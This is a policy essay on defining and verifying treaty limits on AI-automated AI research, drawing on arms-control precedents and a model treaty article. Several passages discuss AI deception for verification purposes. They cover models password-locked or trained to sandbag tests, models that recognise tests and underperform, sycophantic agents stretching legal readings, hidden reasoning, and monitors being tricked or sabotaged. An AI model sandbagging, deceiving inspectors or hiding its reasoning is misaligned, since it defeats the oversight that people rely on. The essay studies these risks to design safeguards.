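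After considering other evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic's threshold of two is well inside that range, so two competent inspectors could honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether it had been crossed.

The cause is even less certain than the speed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made it 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. On these figures, a treaty that forbade AI from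 doubling the pace would not apply to Anthropic, but Anthropic's own wording would, because it requires only that automation was plausibly a substantial cause.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation on a LessWrong page begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI agents for that, because agents were still poor. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, and it may simply have adopted the same technique later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Outsiders can't check this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

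The scores of released models are also not enough to show whether AI progress has lastingly accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely, so treaty inspectors would need to see those as well.

The tests may also measure the wrong thing. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that developers train models on the kind of problem that a program can grade. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded their attempts. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. Progress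 on tasks that a program can grade could therefore double while progress on research judgment lagged far behind.

The disagreement over when Anthropic crossed its threshold shows how hard the wording is to apply. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it said a factor above two was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold.

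Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026) reports that on November 2 Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. A week later it said its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall rate of progress. But a treaty obligation needs a starting date, and the possible dates here are almost four months apart.

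Staff surveys would be an easier but unreliable way to estimate the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May 2026, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging their own speedup.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

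Drafters could avoid the question of cause by limiting measured progress, whoever or whatever produced it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure for this called pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss is the average, over a text the model has not seen, of

> −ln(the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

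If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69. At 60%, the loss is 0.51, so lower is better. Researchers often report the same result as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

In November OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. METR's analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that the decline in loss abruptly became 7.1 times as fast in February 2026, going from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year.

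Measured by loss, OpenAI's progress has arguably already exceeded the speed in the company's own fivefold threshold, but two broader indices of ability show no such acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If a treaty limited "the speed of AI progress" without naming a measure, OpenAI would be far over the limit by loss and comfortably under it by the broader indices.

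The cause of the break is also disputed. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power all at once. gw doesn't insist that this is right, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on.

Pachocki's proposal would not require anyone to settle that. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki wants the measure to "inform shared safety standards" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Inspectors could calculate the loss with a short program, and they would all get the same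 answer for the same model and text.

The main weakness of a limit on pretraining loss is that it doesn't account for what developers do to a model after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica relays Anthropic's warning that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods.

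The verification body would also have to choose the test text carefully. OpenAI can't use its private code to test a rival's model without showing the code to the rival or obtaining the model. If companies knew the test text in advance, they could train on it. The verification body would therefore need a secret collection of new text. It would also have to measure loss per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

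### A fixed limit on task length

The May 2026 essay on OpenAI's red line proposes another fixed limit and criticizes the existing threshold, partly for its timing. If AI progress ran at five times its 2024 speed for six months before OpenAI stopped, 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate would already have happened. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. Outside organizations tested its GPT-5.5 model for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement, the only tracked category with no external evaluator.

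The essay recommends that companies halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, and that an independent body judge when this has happened. A time horizon of two months means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. The threshold is based on the roughly two months a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The essay describes the number as somewhat arbitrary, but a number agreed in advance is much harder to dispute than "several months" of "generational" progress.

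A treaty would still have to specify whether a month means a month of full-time work or a calendar month. Two months is about 350 hours under the first definition and about 1,460 under the second. The essay assumes that time horizons double every three and a half months, so the choice would move the halt by about seven months.

Measuring such long tasks would be slow and expensive. If evaluators wanted three people to attempt each of 50 tasks, they would need 300 months, or 25 years, of skilled work before testing any model. They could estimate the times instead, but companies would dispute the estimates. METR's evaluators already find research abilities harder to measure than before, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

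### Limits on training data and test scores

Scher considers simpler proxies, which would keep developers from building models that can do AI research at all. One is the 5% cap on code in training data. A program could count the code without showing inspectors the rest of the data, so this is among the easier rules to check.

But a cap on code as a share of training data allows more code as the total grows. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, of which about 17% were code. Under a 5% cap, it could still have used 780 billion tokens of code, more than twice the amount of text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A developer could also teach programming after pretraining, by rewarding the model for programs that work, so the cap would have to count those programs too. The cap would also make models worse at ordinary programming, which many customers pay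 for.

Scher's other proxy is to require low scores on tests of AI research. Anthropic's regular speed test could be used for this, with a rule that a model must not be able to double the speed of the sample training code. This would target the dangerous ability more directly than a limit on data. But a low score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than a high score is that it has it.

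A model that designs a better training method during a test has the ability to do so, unless it had already seen the answer. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had too few attempts, poor instructions or the wrong tools. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived on all of its measures except one index. This may be because the test behind that index gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

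Repeating the test helps, but it can't rule out a low success rate. If a model fails 300 independent attempts in a row, inspectors can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. A company that makes 10,000 attempts at a success rate just under 1% would still succeed almost 100 times, and a single good training method might be enough.

That calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can on the tests. Companies want high scores today, but under a treaty they would want low ones. A developer could give its model little time to reason during tests, or secretly train it to fail. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Such a model would look harmless to inspectors without the password, and comparing hashes wouldn't expose the deception, because the company would be using the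 same model the inspectors had tested.

A model might also underperform without instruction from its developer, if it recognized a test and had a reason to appear weak. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A speed limit would have the same weakness, because a company could appear to have slowed down by reporting poor scores for its newest models.

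Scher's catalog includes a way to use high test scores instead. Inspectors would look for unexplained gains in ability. If a company trains a model with an approved method and 10^23 FLOP, and the model performs like older ones that needed 10^24, somebody has probably done restricted research. This would catch careless violators, though a company that expected the test could hide the gain.

The best defense against deliberate failure is to train the model briefly on correct solutions and test it again. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that a few good examples were often enough to restore an ability that a password had locked. A model that lacked the ability would learn much less from so few. But inspectors would need to change the model's parameters, or at least supervise the company as it changes a copy. They would also need correct solutions to hard problems in AI research, which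 the treaty is supposed to keep anyone from producing.

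## Precise rules against broad standards

If a treaty caps computer code at 5% of a model's training data, inspectors know exactly what to count. Companies know what to avoid, and can look for other ways to teach their models to program. A ban on "research that materially speeds up AI progress" would cover every such method, but nobody could say in advance exactly which research it forbids. Lawyers call the cap a rule, because it settles in advance what people may not do, and the ban a standard, because it states an aim that somebody must then apply case by case.

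Inspectors need precise rules to reach consistent verdicts, but a company trying to evade those rules can change whatever is measured and continue the research. A broad standard, such as one covering any automated research that speeds up AI progress, would still apply if the company relabeled its experiments. However, broad standards make verdicts easier to dispute and discourage lawful research, because a laboratory can't be sure what a rival government will later call a violation.

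Fixed criteria help evaders most when evasion is easy and doesn't reduce their research. A rule about who launches jobs is easy to escape, because an employee can launch an agent's job in a few seconds. But a company that escapes a limit on chips by using fewer chips does less research. Drafters can therefore reduce the conflict between precise rules and broad standards by basing their rules on things that the research needs. Vague wording also tends to slow cautious laboratories, which drop borderline projects, more than reckless ones, which continue and argue later.

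### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, treats the choice largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to study the problem in advance. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to comply and whoever judges them afterward have to work out what it means. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

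It follows that a rule pays off when the same question comes up often. Roughly, a rule is cheaper if

> n × L × s > F

where n is the number of cases a week, L is the number of weeks before the rule goes out of date, s is the saving per case, and F is the extra cost of writing the rule. Suppose a numerical threshold costs $10 million more to negotiate than a vague phrase, and saves $500 of expert time per case. At 10,000 workloads a week, it pays for itself in two weeks. For the largest training runs, the sum comes out differently. If there are five a year and the threshold saves $100,000 on each, it takes 20 years to pay for itself, and a standard is probably the better choice.

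Fast technical change favors standards because it makes rules obsolete sooner. But AI agents also multiply the number of cases, so a rule gets more use before it expires. For routine experiments, even a threshold that lasted only six months would be worth the effort of writing it. This calculation leaves out the harm a rule does by forbidding the wrong things, which grows as the rule ages.

In 2002, the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable, but that broad principles give more when it is complex, changing and worth a lot of money, because well-advised companies exploit the gaps between rules. Automated AI research fits the second description. However, principles give certainty only if regulators and companies come to share an understanding of them, which is hard within one country and much harder between rival countries.

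Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its details are decided. A rule can be crude, and a standard can become detailed as rulings accumulate. Treaty drafters could therefore start with a standard for a new kind of research and replace it with a rule once inspectors have seen enough cases.

### A broad ban with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad standard with precise rules. Under the definitions published by the OPCW, the organization that carries out the convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as medicine, industry or protection against poison gas, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Separate lists, called schedules, identify chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection.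 The ban still covers a newly invented poison that is not on the schedules.

The phrase about types and quantities lets inspectors judge purpose from things they can measure. A few grams of nerve agent might be for testing gas masks, but ten tonnes could not be. The convention applies a similar test to factories. A plant can count as a weapons facility if it makes an unlisted chemical that would be useful in weapons and that has no lawful use above one tonne a year in that country.

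The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals change slowly. On March 4, 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied decades earlier. The poison was not on any of the lists. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains that the OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into Novichoks in 2011 but could not verify any of the published formulas, which contradicted each other.

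That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to the strictest list. Each family was a template with four parts that could vary in size. Together the templates covered about 300 billion molecules, not counting ring-shaped variations. Russia objected that some of these might be fairly harmless and that two families might not be enough. Its own proposal had five parts, and its versions of the two families covered just seven molecules. Both sides wrote precise rules, but their versions of the two families differed in breadth by a factor of tens of billions.

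The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian one in February, largely because one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for the list. Russia and Burundi then objected within a 90-day window, so both proposals went to a conference of all the parties. Russia dropped the disputed part, and on November 27 the conference adopted the two proposals as the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). After a further 180 days, the changes took effect on June 7, 2020, according to Costanzi Research. That was 600 days after the first proposal.

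The Arms Control Association points out that the convention had always banned the use of these chemicals as weapons. Listing them added the duty to declare them and accept inspection. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the change, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was still unlisted, although its structure combined features of listed chemicals. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

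The broad definition covered the Navalny poison, but it couldn't be used to establish who was responsible. In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not address the questions.

A treaty on AI research could copy this structure, but inspectors would have a harder job. Chemists can identify a poison from a victim's blood, but an illegal AI experiment leaves no victim to examine. Quantity is also better evidence of purpose in chemistry, because almost nobody has a lawful need for a tonne of nerve agent, while a company may need 100,000 AI chips to serve its customers.

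### An explosion that nobody defined

The drafters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 wrote a short prohibition and did not define its central term. NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) prints Article I, in which each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The words "any other" extend the ban to explosions for any purpose. Without them, a state could have tested a weapon and called it an explosion for mining. For much of the negotiations, China wanted the treaty to allow such peaceful explosions.

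Goldblat (1997) explains that the missing definition led to a dispute over hydronuclear experiments, which release small amounts of nuclear energy. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, France and Britain wanted an exception for safety tests, and the American government counted energy releases up to the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms of explosive as zero. The Hiroshima bomb released about eight million times that much energy. The institute also records that China feared it lacked the technology for such tiny tests and wanted to ban any weapon test that "releases nuclear energy".

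The negotiators eventually set no numerical limit. The American government's analysis of the treaty, in FAS's *Article I*, explains briefly that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably have caused problems. Presumably, any number would have permitted tests below it, and any list of forbidden experiments would have omitted those that weapon designers devised later.

The United States gave examples of work it would continue under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, including computer modeling, laser fusion with tiny fuel pellets, and subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty's negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because preparation was too difficult to define and too costly to verify. Drafters trying to ban planning for automated AI research would have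 the same difficulty.

The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty now all understand an explosion to mean a test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). This threshold is simple and comes from physics. No comparable threshold is known at which automated research becomes self-sustaining, so drafters of an AI treaty can't assume that everyone has the same one in mind.

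States that agree on what the test ban treaty prohibits can still dispute whether a test took place. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, but the available seismic data are inconclusive. A more precise definition would not settle the dispute, which is about what happened underground. Short-notice inspections might settle it, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force, and nine of the states that must ratify it first have not done so. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that on September 30 the American government set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small tests.

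If a treaty banned all automated AI research, even in small amounts, drafters would not have to choose a threshold. But inspectors would miss many small violations, and governments would trade accusations that nobody could confirm.

### A technical definition that caught the defenders

The technical wording of export controls on hacking tools turned out to be too broad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, which each member then controls under its own law. In December 2013, the group added controls related to "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

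The definition looked precise, but it could also cover security research. It applied to software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it. Security researchers write code that defeats a computer's protections to prove that a flaw is real. Under the new wording, a researcher who sent such a proof to a foreign software maker might need an export license.

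When the United States Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and never put that version into effect. The same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Researchers at the contest win prizes for finding flaws that manufacturers then repair, so the controls had discouraged work that makes computers safer.

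In December 2017, the members revised the text to exempt technology that people exchange to report and repair vulnerabilities or to respond to attacks. They also narrowed "operation" and "communication" to "command and control". The exemption for reporting vulnerabilities depends partly on who receives the information, which investigators can check more easily than what the sender intended.

The original definition failed because it described how the software works, and attackers and defenders use software that works in much the same way. A technique-based definition of automated AI research would probably catch safety researchers for the same reason. Even after the problem was obvious, the members took two years to agree on a fix, and the American government did not put the revised controls into effect until 2022.

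### Keeping the wording current

The usual way to keep a treaty up to date is to put the technical details in an annex that parties can change without renegotiating the rest. The Novichok case shows that this can still be slow. Even if nobody objects, the 90 days for objections and the 180 days before a change takes effect add up to nine months. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it in less time.

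Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, parties that can't reach consensus can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every party after six months. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which is slower and binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let its parties lower a computing threshold by vote, but require a state's separate consent before restricting a new kind of research on its territory.

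States care about this because a treaty binds them only if they consent, and many constitutions give parliament a say in that consent. In 2006 a United States appeals court refused to enforce certain later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties as American law, because it worried that enforcing them would mean Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body.

MIRI's earliest draft prioritizes speed. Under *Article VIII*, the treaty's Research Controls division could change the definition of restricted research, its categories and the boundary between controlled and banned work if conditions changed or if a researcher, organization or party asked. Another clause gives the treaty's Technical Secretariat a similar power under a procedure in a different article, so it isn't entirely clear who would make the final decision. The only limit *Article VIII* places on these changes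 is the article's purpose of preventing research that advances frontier AI or undermines the treaty. A government might join to restrict new training methods and later find that the treaty also restricted better tools for agents.

That might be the change the treaty needed, but if making it took 600 days, the treaty would not cover several generations of models. As a compromise, the division could restrict a new category immediately, but the restriction would expire after 180 days unless the parties voted to keep it. Laboratories would also need time to stop newly restricted work safely, because it would be unfair to make an experiment illegal halfway through.

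Binding interpretation is quicker than amendment because the treaty text stays the same. Canada, Mexico and the United States gave themselves this power in their 1994 trade agreement. In 2001 they used it to announce a narrow reading of "fair and equitable treatment" after arbitrators had read it broadly in companies' favor. Some arbitrators complained that this was really an amendment. The procedure works only if the governments agree, so it would not have resolved the dispute over lasers under the ABM Treaty.

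An expiry date forces parties to look at the wording again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 on the basis of a commitment to finish negotiating the nuclear test ban by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). The deadline gave states without nuclear weapons leverage. If the limits in an AI treaty simply disappeared when they expired, a state that wanted the treaty to fail would have the same leverage. Drafters could avoid this by having a stricter threshold automatically replace an expired one. Parties that wanted to keep doing research would then have a reason to negotiate a new threshold.

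### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents. A treaty-following agent would obey its user except when an instruction would breach a named treaty. One possible use is to limit "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research".

Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would write out its reasoning. It would look for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it could consult other law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the chance that the plan breached the treaty, and refuse if that chance exceeded an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could define.

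The proposal addresses a weakness of treaties when AI agents are widespread. An agent that serves only its employer's interests might exploit a loophole, or break the treaty outright, without anyone ordering it to. It has no career to lose and is less likely than a human employee to alert a journalist. The article cites experiments in which AI systems complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. If agents refused to help evade the treaty, inspectors might not need to see as much of a laboratory's research.

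Treaty-following agents could also change Kaplow's calculation. The main drawback of a standard is the cost of judging every case, but an agent can make thousands of judgments a day quite cheaply. Drafters could then close loopholes with broad wording without having to pay for many lawyers. AI systems already do fairly well at legal work. In a 2025 international moot court competition, judges gave anonymous AI-written arguments average to superior scores, although they found the legal analysis weaker than the organization.

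Even if AI agents can judge quickly whether experiments are legal, their judgments are useful only if they are honest and consistent. Developers often train models on people's approval, which can make the models sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic agent might strain the treaty's wording to suit its employer, or assume unlikely facts that would make a planned experiment legal. An American agent and a Chinese agent could then reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment. Starting in 1985, lawyers argued for years over one passage of the ABM Treaty, and agents could create similar disputes thousands of times a day.

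Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal the problem. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The models described the correct method for identifying such rules but then used inappropriate sources, such as reports by non-profits. In law, a false premise often makes the desired conclusion easier to reach, whereas in some other kinds of problem a false step leads to a wrong answer that somebody will notice. Penalizing a model during training for bad reasoning can also teach it to hide that reasoning.

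Governments could test the agents' verdicts, without examining the reasoning behind them, until they agreed that the verdicts were acceptable. Inspectors could plant forbidden requests among real ones, as they could with human approvers, but could run far more of these tests on agents. This seems the most practical version of the idea, though an agent that recognized a test might behave better than usual.

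Testing each request separately would miss two ways around the treaty. A company could split a forbidden project into a thousand harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different agent. Small risks could also add up. If the treaty allowed any action with less than a 5% chance of being a breach, agents that took 10,000 actions a week, each with a 4% chance, would commit about 400 breaches a week while following their instructions correctly. The limit on legal risk would therefore have to apply to the whole project.

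A laboratory that wanted to cheat could also retrain its agents to ignore the treaty or use other agents. Inspectors could compare the hashes of the agents' parameters and standing instructions with those of the versions they had tested at a declared facility, but not at a secret site. The proposal is therefore better at keeping honest laboratories from breaking the treaty by accident than at stopping dishonest ones. It also concentrates on agents that governments deploy and leaves out those of private companies, which do most automated AI research.

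## A combined definition applied to hard cases

No single basis for a definition is enough, but a treaty could combine several, using each only for what it does well. The article below is an illustration that no government has proposed, and its numbers are placeholders.

> **Model article (illustration only)**
>
> **1. Declaration.** Each party shall declare every organization on its territory that owns or rents more than eight H100 chips or their equivalent, whatever it uses them for.
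>
> **2. Banned acts.** Restricted research is work in which AI agents develop or test ways to train AI models, or improve the software that research agents run on. In restricted research, nobody may:
> (a) run an experiment that an AI agent designed unless a named person has approved it, and nobody may approve more than 20 experiments a day;
> (b) use a new model until 60 days after filing its hash with the inspectors;
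> (c) let an AI agent change the approvals or records that this article requires.
>
> **3. Evasion.** This article exists to keep people in charge of research that makes AI more capable. If the panel in paragraph 6 finds that a practice defeats this purpose, everyone shall stop the practice, even if paragraph 2 or 4 allows it.
>
> **4. Safe harbours.** Paragraphs 2(a) and 2(b) do not apply to:
> (a) tests that change neither a model nor the software around it;
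> (b) searches among settings that a person listed and registered beforehand;
> (c) safety research, if the organization publishes its code and results within 90 days;
> (d) research by a group with no more than eight H100s in total, on the same condition.
>
> **5. Records.** Every declared organization shall log each computing job, with its owner, chips, times and code, and any AI agent that designed or started it. If more than 1% of its chip time is missing from the log, inspectors shall treat the excess as a violation unless the organization can explain it. Inspectors may also investigate any model that performs much better than its logged training can explain.
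>
> **6. Disputes.** If it is unclear whether this article covers a job, inspectors may suspend the job for up to 14 days. A technical panel shall rule within that time and publish its reasons, leaving out the organization's secrets. Inspectors shall follow the ruling in later cases.

### What each paragraph is for

The declaration requirement guards against an organization deciding for itself that its research isn't restricted and never telling anyone. It depends on a chip count because inspectors can check that without knowing what the chips are for. A film studio with 30 chips would have to fill in a form but could carry on as before. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds in a similarly limited way, to identify models that warrant notification and closer scrutiny. MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips was eight H100s in an early draft of its agreement, which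 Scher (2025) described in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and the published version raised it to 16.

The list of banned acts is short so that two inspectors with the same logs will reach the same verdict. It also does not restrict anyone who invents a training method without AI agents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants any slowdown to target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. The list is meant to do that, although nobody has shown that 20 approvals or 60 days is the right number.

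Companies will find practices that the list doesn't cover, and the evasion clause is for those. It applies only after a ruling, so that nobody gets punished for something that looked legal at the time. The drawback is that the first company to find a loophole can use it until inspectors notice and the panel rules.

Without safe harbours, cautious laboratories would abandon useful work. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, includes them in a proposed law that would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI liable for any harm it did. Ordinary liability would apply to models trained with less than a tenth of the computing that the essay's caps allow. The condition that safety research be published comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company that did ordinary capabilities research under this exception would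 pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published, which is easier than judging whether the work was really about safety.

The records paragraph is meant to stop companies from leaving convenient gaps in their logs. The log it requires resembles one that Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, where each research job carries pointers to the agent that started it and to any agents and jobs it starts. Inspectors could follow these pointers back from an experiment to see whether a person started the chain. The 1% allowance is for crashes and honest mistakes, but at a company with 100,000 chips it amounts to 1,000 chips.

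The disputes procedure keeps two governments from each enforcing its own reading for years. MIRI's agreement is tougher in one respect. The panel in the model article can only interpret the text, while the head of the MIRI agreement's technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency. According to Scher and colleagues, such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto there. The panel could borrow a confidentiality rule from *Article IV* on the website If Anyone Builds It, part of MIRI's earliest draft. Under that article, the inspecting agency keeps declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives every party enough information to judge for itself.

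### Matching the article to evidence

Scher's catalog lists 28 mechanisms: eight for finding or deterring covert projects, twelve for declared organizations, five for declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher notes that five of them aren't verification in the usual sense. One is having world leaders state publicly that secret AI research is a serious offense.

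| Part of the article | Main mechanisms | How ready they are, according to Scher |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants | The first two would be straightforward. Chemical weapons inspectors have a right to short-notice inspections, but no state has ever invoked it |
| Banned acts | AI-assisted code review, inference monitoring, interviews | Interviews would be straightforward. Code review has commercial forerunners, but inspectors need a way to confirm that it happens every time. Inference monitoring needs research |
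| Evasion | Resident auditors, whistleblowers | Resident inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 |
| Safe harbours | Plans registered in advance, review before publication | Medical research has similar systems, but the effects of AI research are hard to predict |
| Records | Records on request, signed statements from several employees, chip monitoring, tests for unexplained gains | Signed statements would be straightforward. Chip monitoring needs significant research. Tests can only justify a closer look |
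| Disputes | Registered plans, auditors' reports, job records | As above |

Most of the mechanisms governments could use right away depend on people who might reveal what they know. The automated checks that Scher favors for declared laboratories are harder to set up. Many AI companies already scan what customers ask their models, and adding AI research to the list of forbidden uses would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covered everything would be much harder. The reviewing AI also has to be competent, hard to trick, and unlikely to sabotage the inspection.

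MIRI points out that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-resourced government from tampering with the monitoring. IFP wants the American government and industry to build test sites and a fully verifiable data center, which suggests how much is still missing. Until those are built, inspectors would have to enforce the model article mostly through job logs, interviews and their own presence on site.

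### Six cases

Suppose a company's agents design 400 experiments a day, and ten employees launch 40 each. An inspector would ask for the job log and the list of approvals, then question a few of the employees about the previous day's work. Ten people may approve only 200 experiments a day, so the company breaks the article 200 times a day, and the inspector can establish this from the log alone. Having employees launch the experiments doesn't exempt the company, because the rule depends on who designed them. The company could comply by assigning ten more approvers, or it could cheat by having employees retype the agents' plans as their own. Inspectors would probably learn of that only from a whistleblower. Even honest approvers would be reading summaries that the agents wrote.

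The treaty text is easier to apply to a university group, though the merits of the case are harder to judge. A professor and three students have eight H100s and use AI agents to look for better training methods. They don't have to declare anything, and the research is lawful if they publish within 90 days. An inspector who had heard about the project would ask for the paper and for proof of how many chips the group had, including any borrowed from other groups.

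However, Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The university's eight H100s, running at 40% of full speed, could repeat all of them in about three and a half hours. The safe harbour would therefore permit a discovery of that importance and require the group to publish it. Deleting the safe harbour would mean policing every well-equipped computer science department in the world.

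A startup sells a programming tool built around another company's model. The startup's agents rewrite the tool every night and keep the versions that do best on tests. The startup trains no models and owns no chips, but its use of the model occupies the equivalent of 60 chips. The inspector would need the model company's records, which may not include the startup's prompts because some customers' contracts forbid the model company from keeping them. AI researchers and people who build websites both use the tool, so the verdict depends on whether it counts as "software that research agents run on".

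This case should go to the panel. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard and that many edge cases exist. A panel might rule that software counts if its developer tests it on AI research tasks. The startup could then test on ordinary programming tasks instead and probably get much of the same improvement.

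Nine agents at a large laboratory look for better ways to supervise models stronger than their supervisors, much as Anthropic's agents did. The inspector asks for the published code and compares it with the code in the job log. If they match, the work is lawful, even though nobody approved the individual experiments and the result will also improve the company's products. Lifland and colleagues would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, because companies might otherwise avoid using their best models in safety research. But the withheld code might contain the most valuable technique. Lifland and colleagues suggest initially allowing about 5% of a company's computing for such research, little enough to tolerate even if all of it went to making AI more capable.

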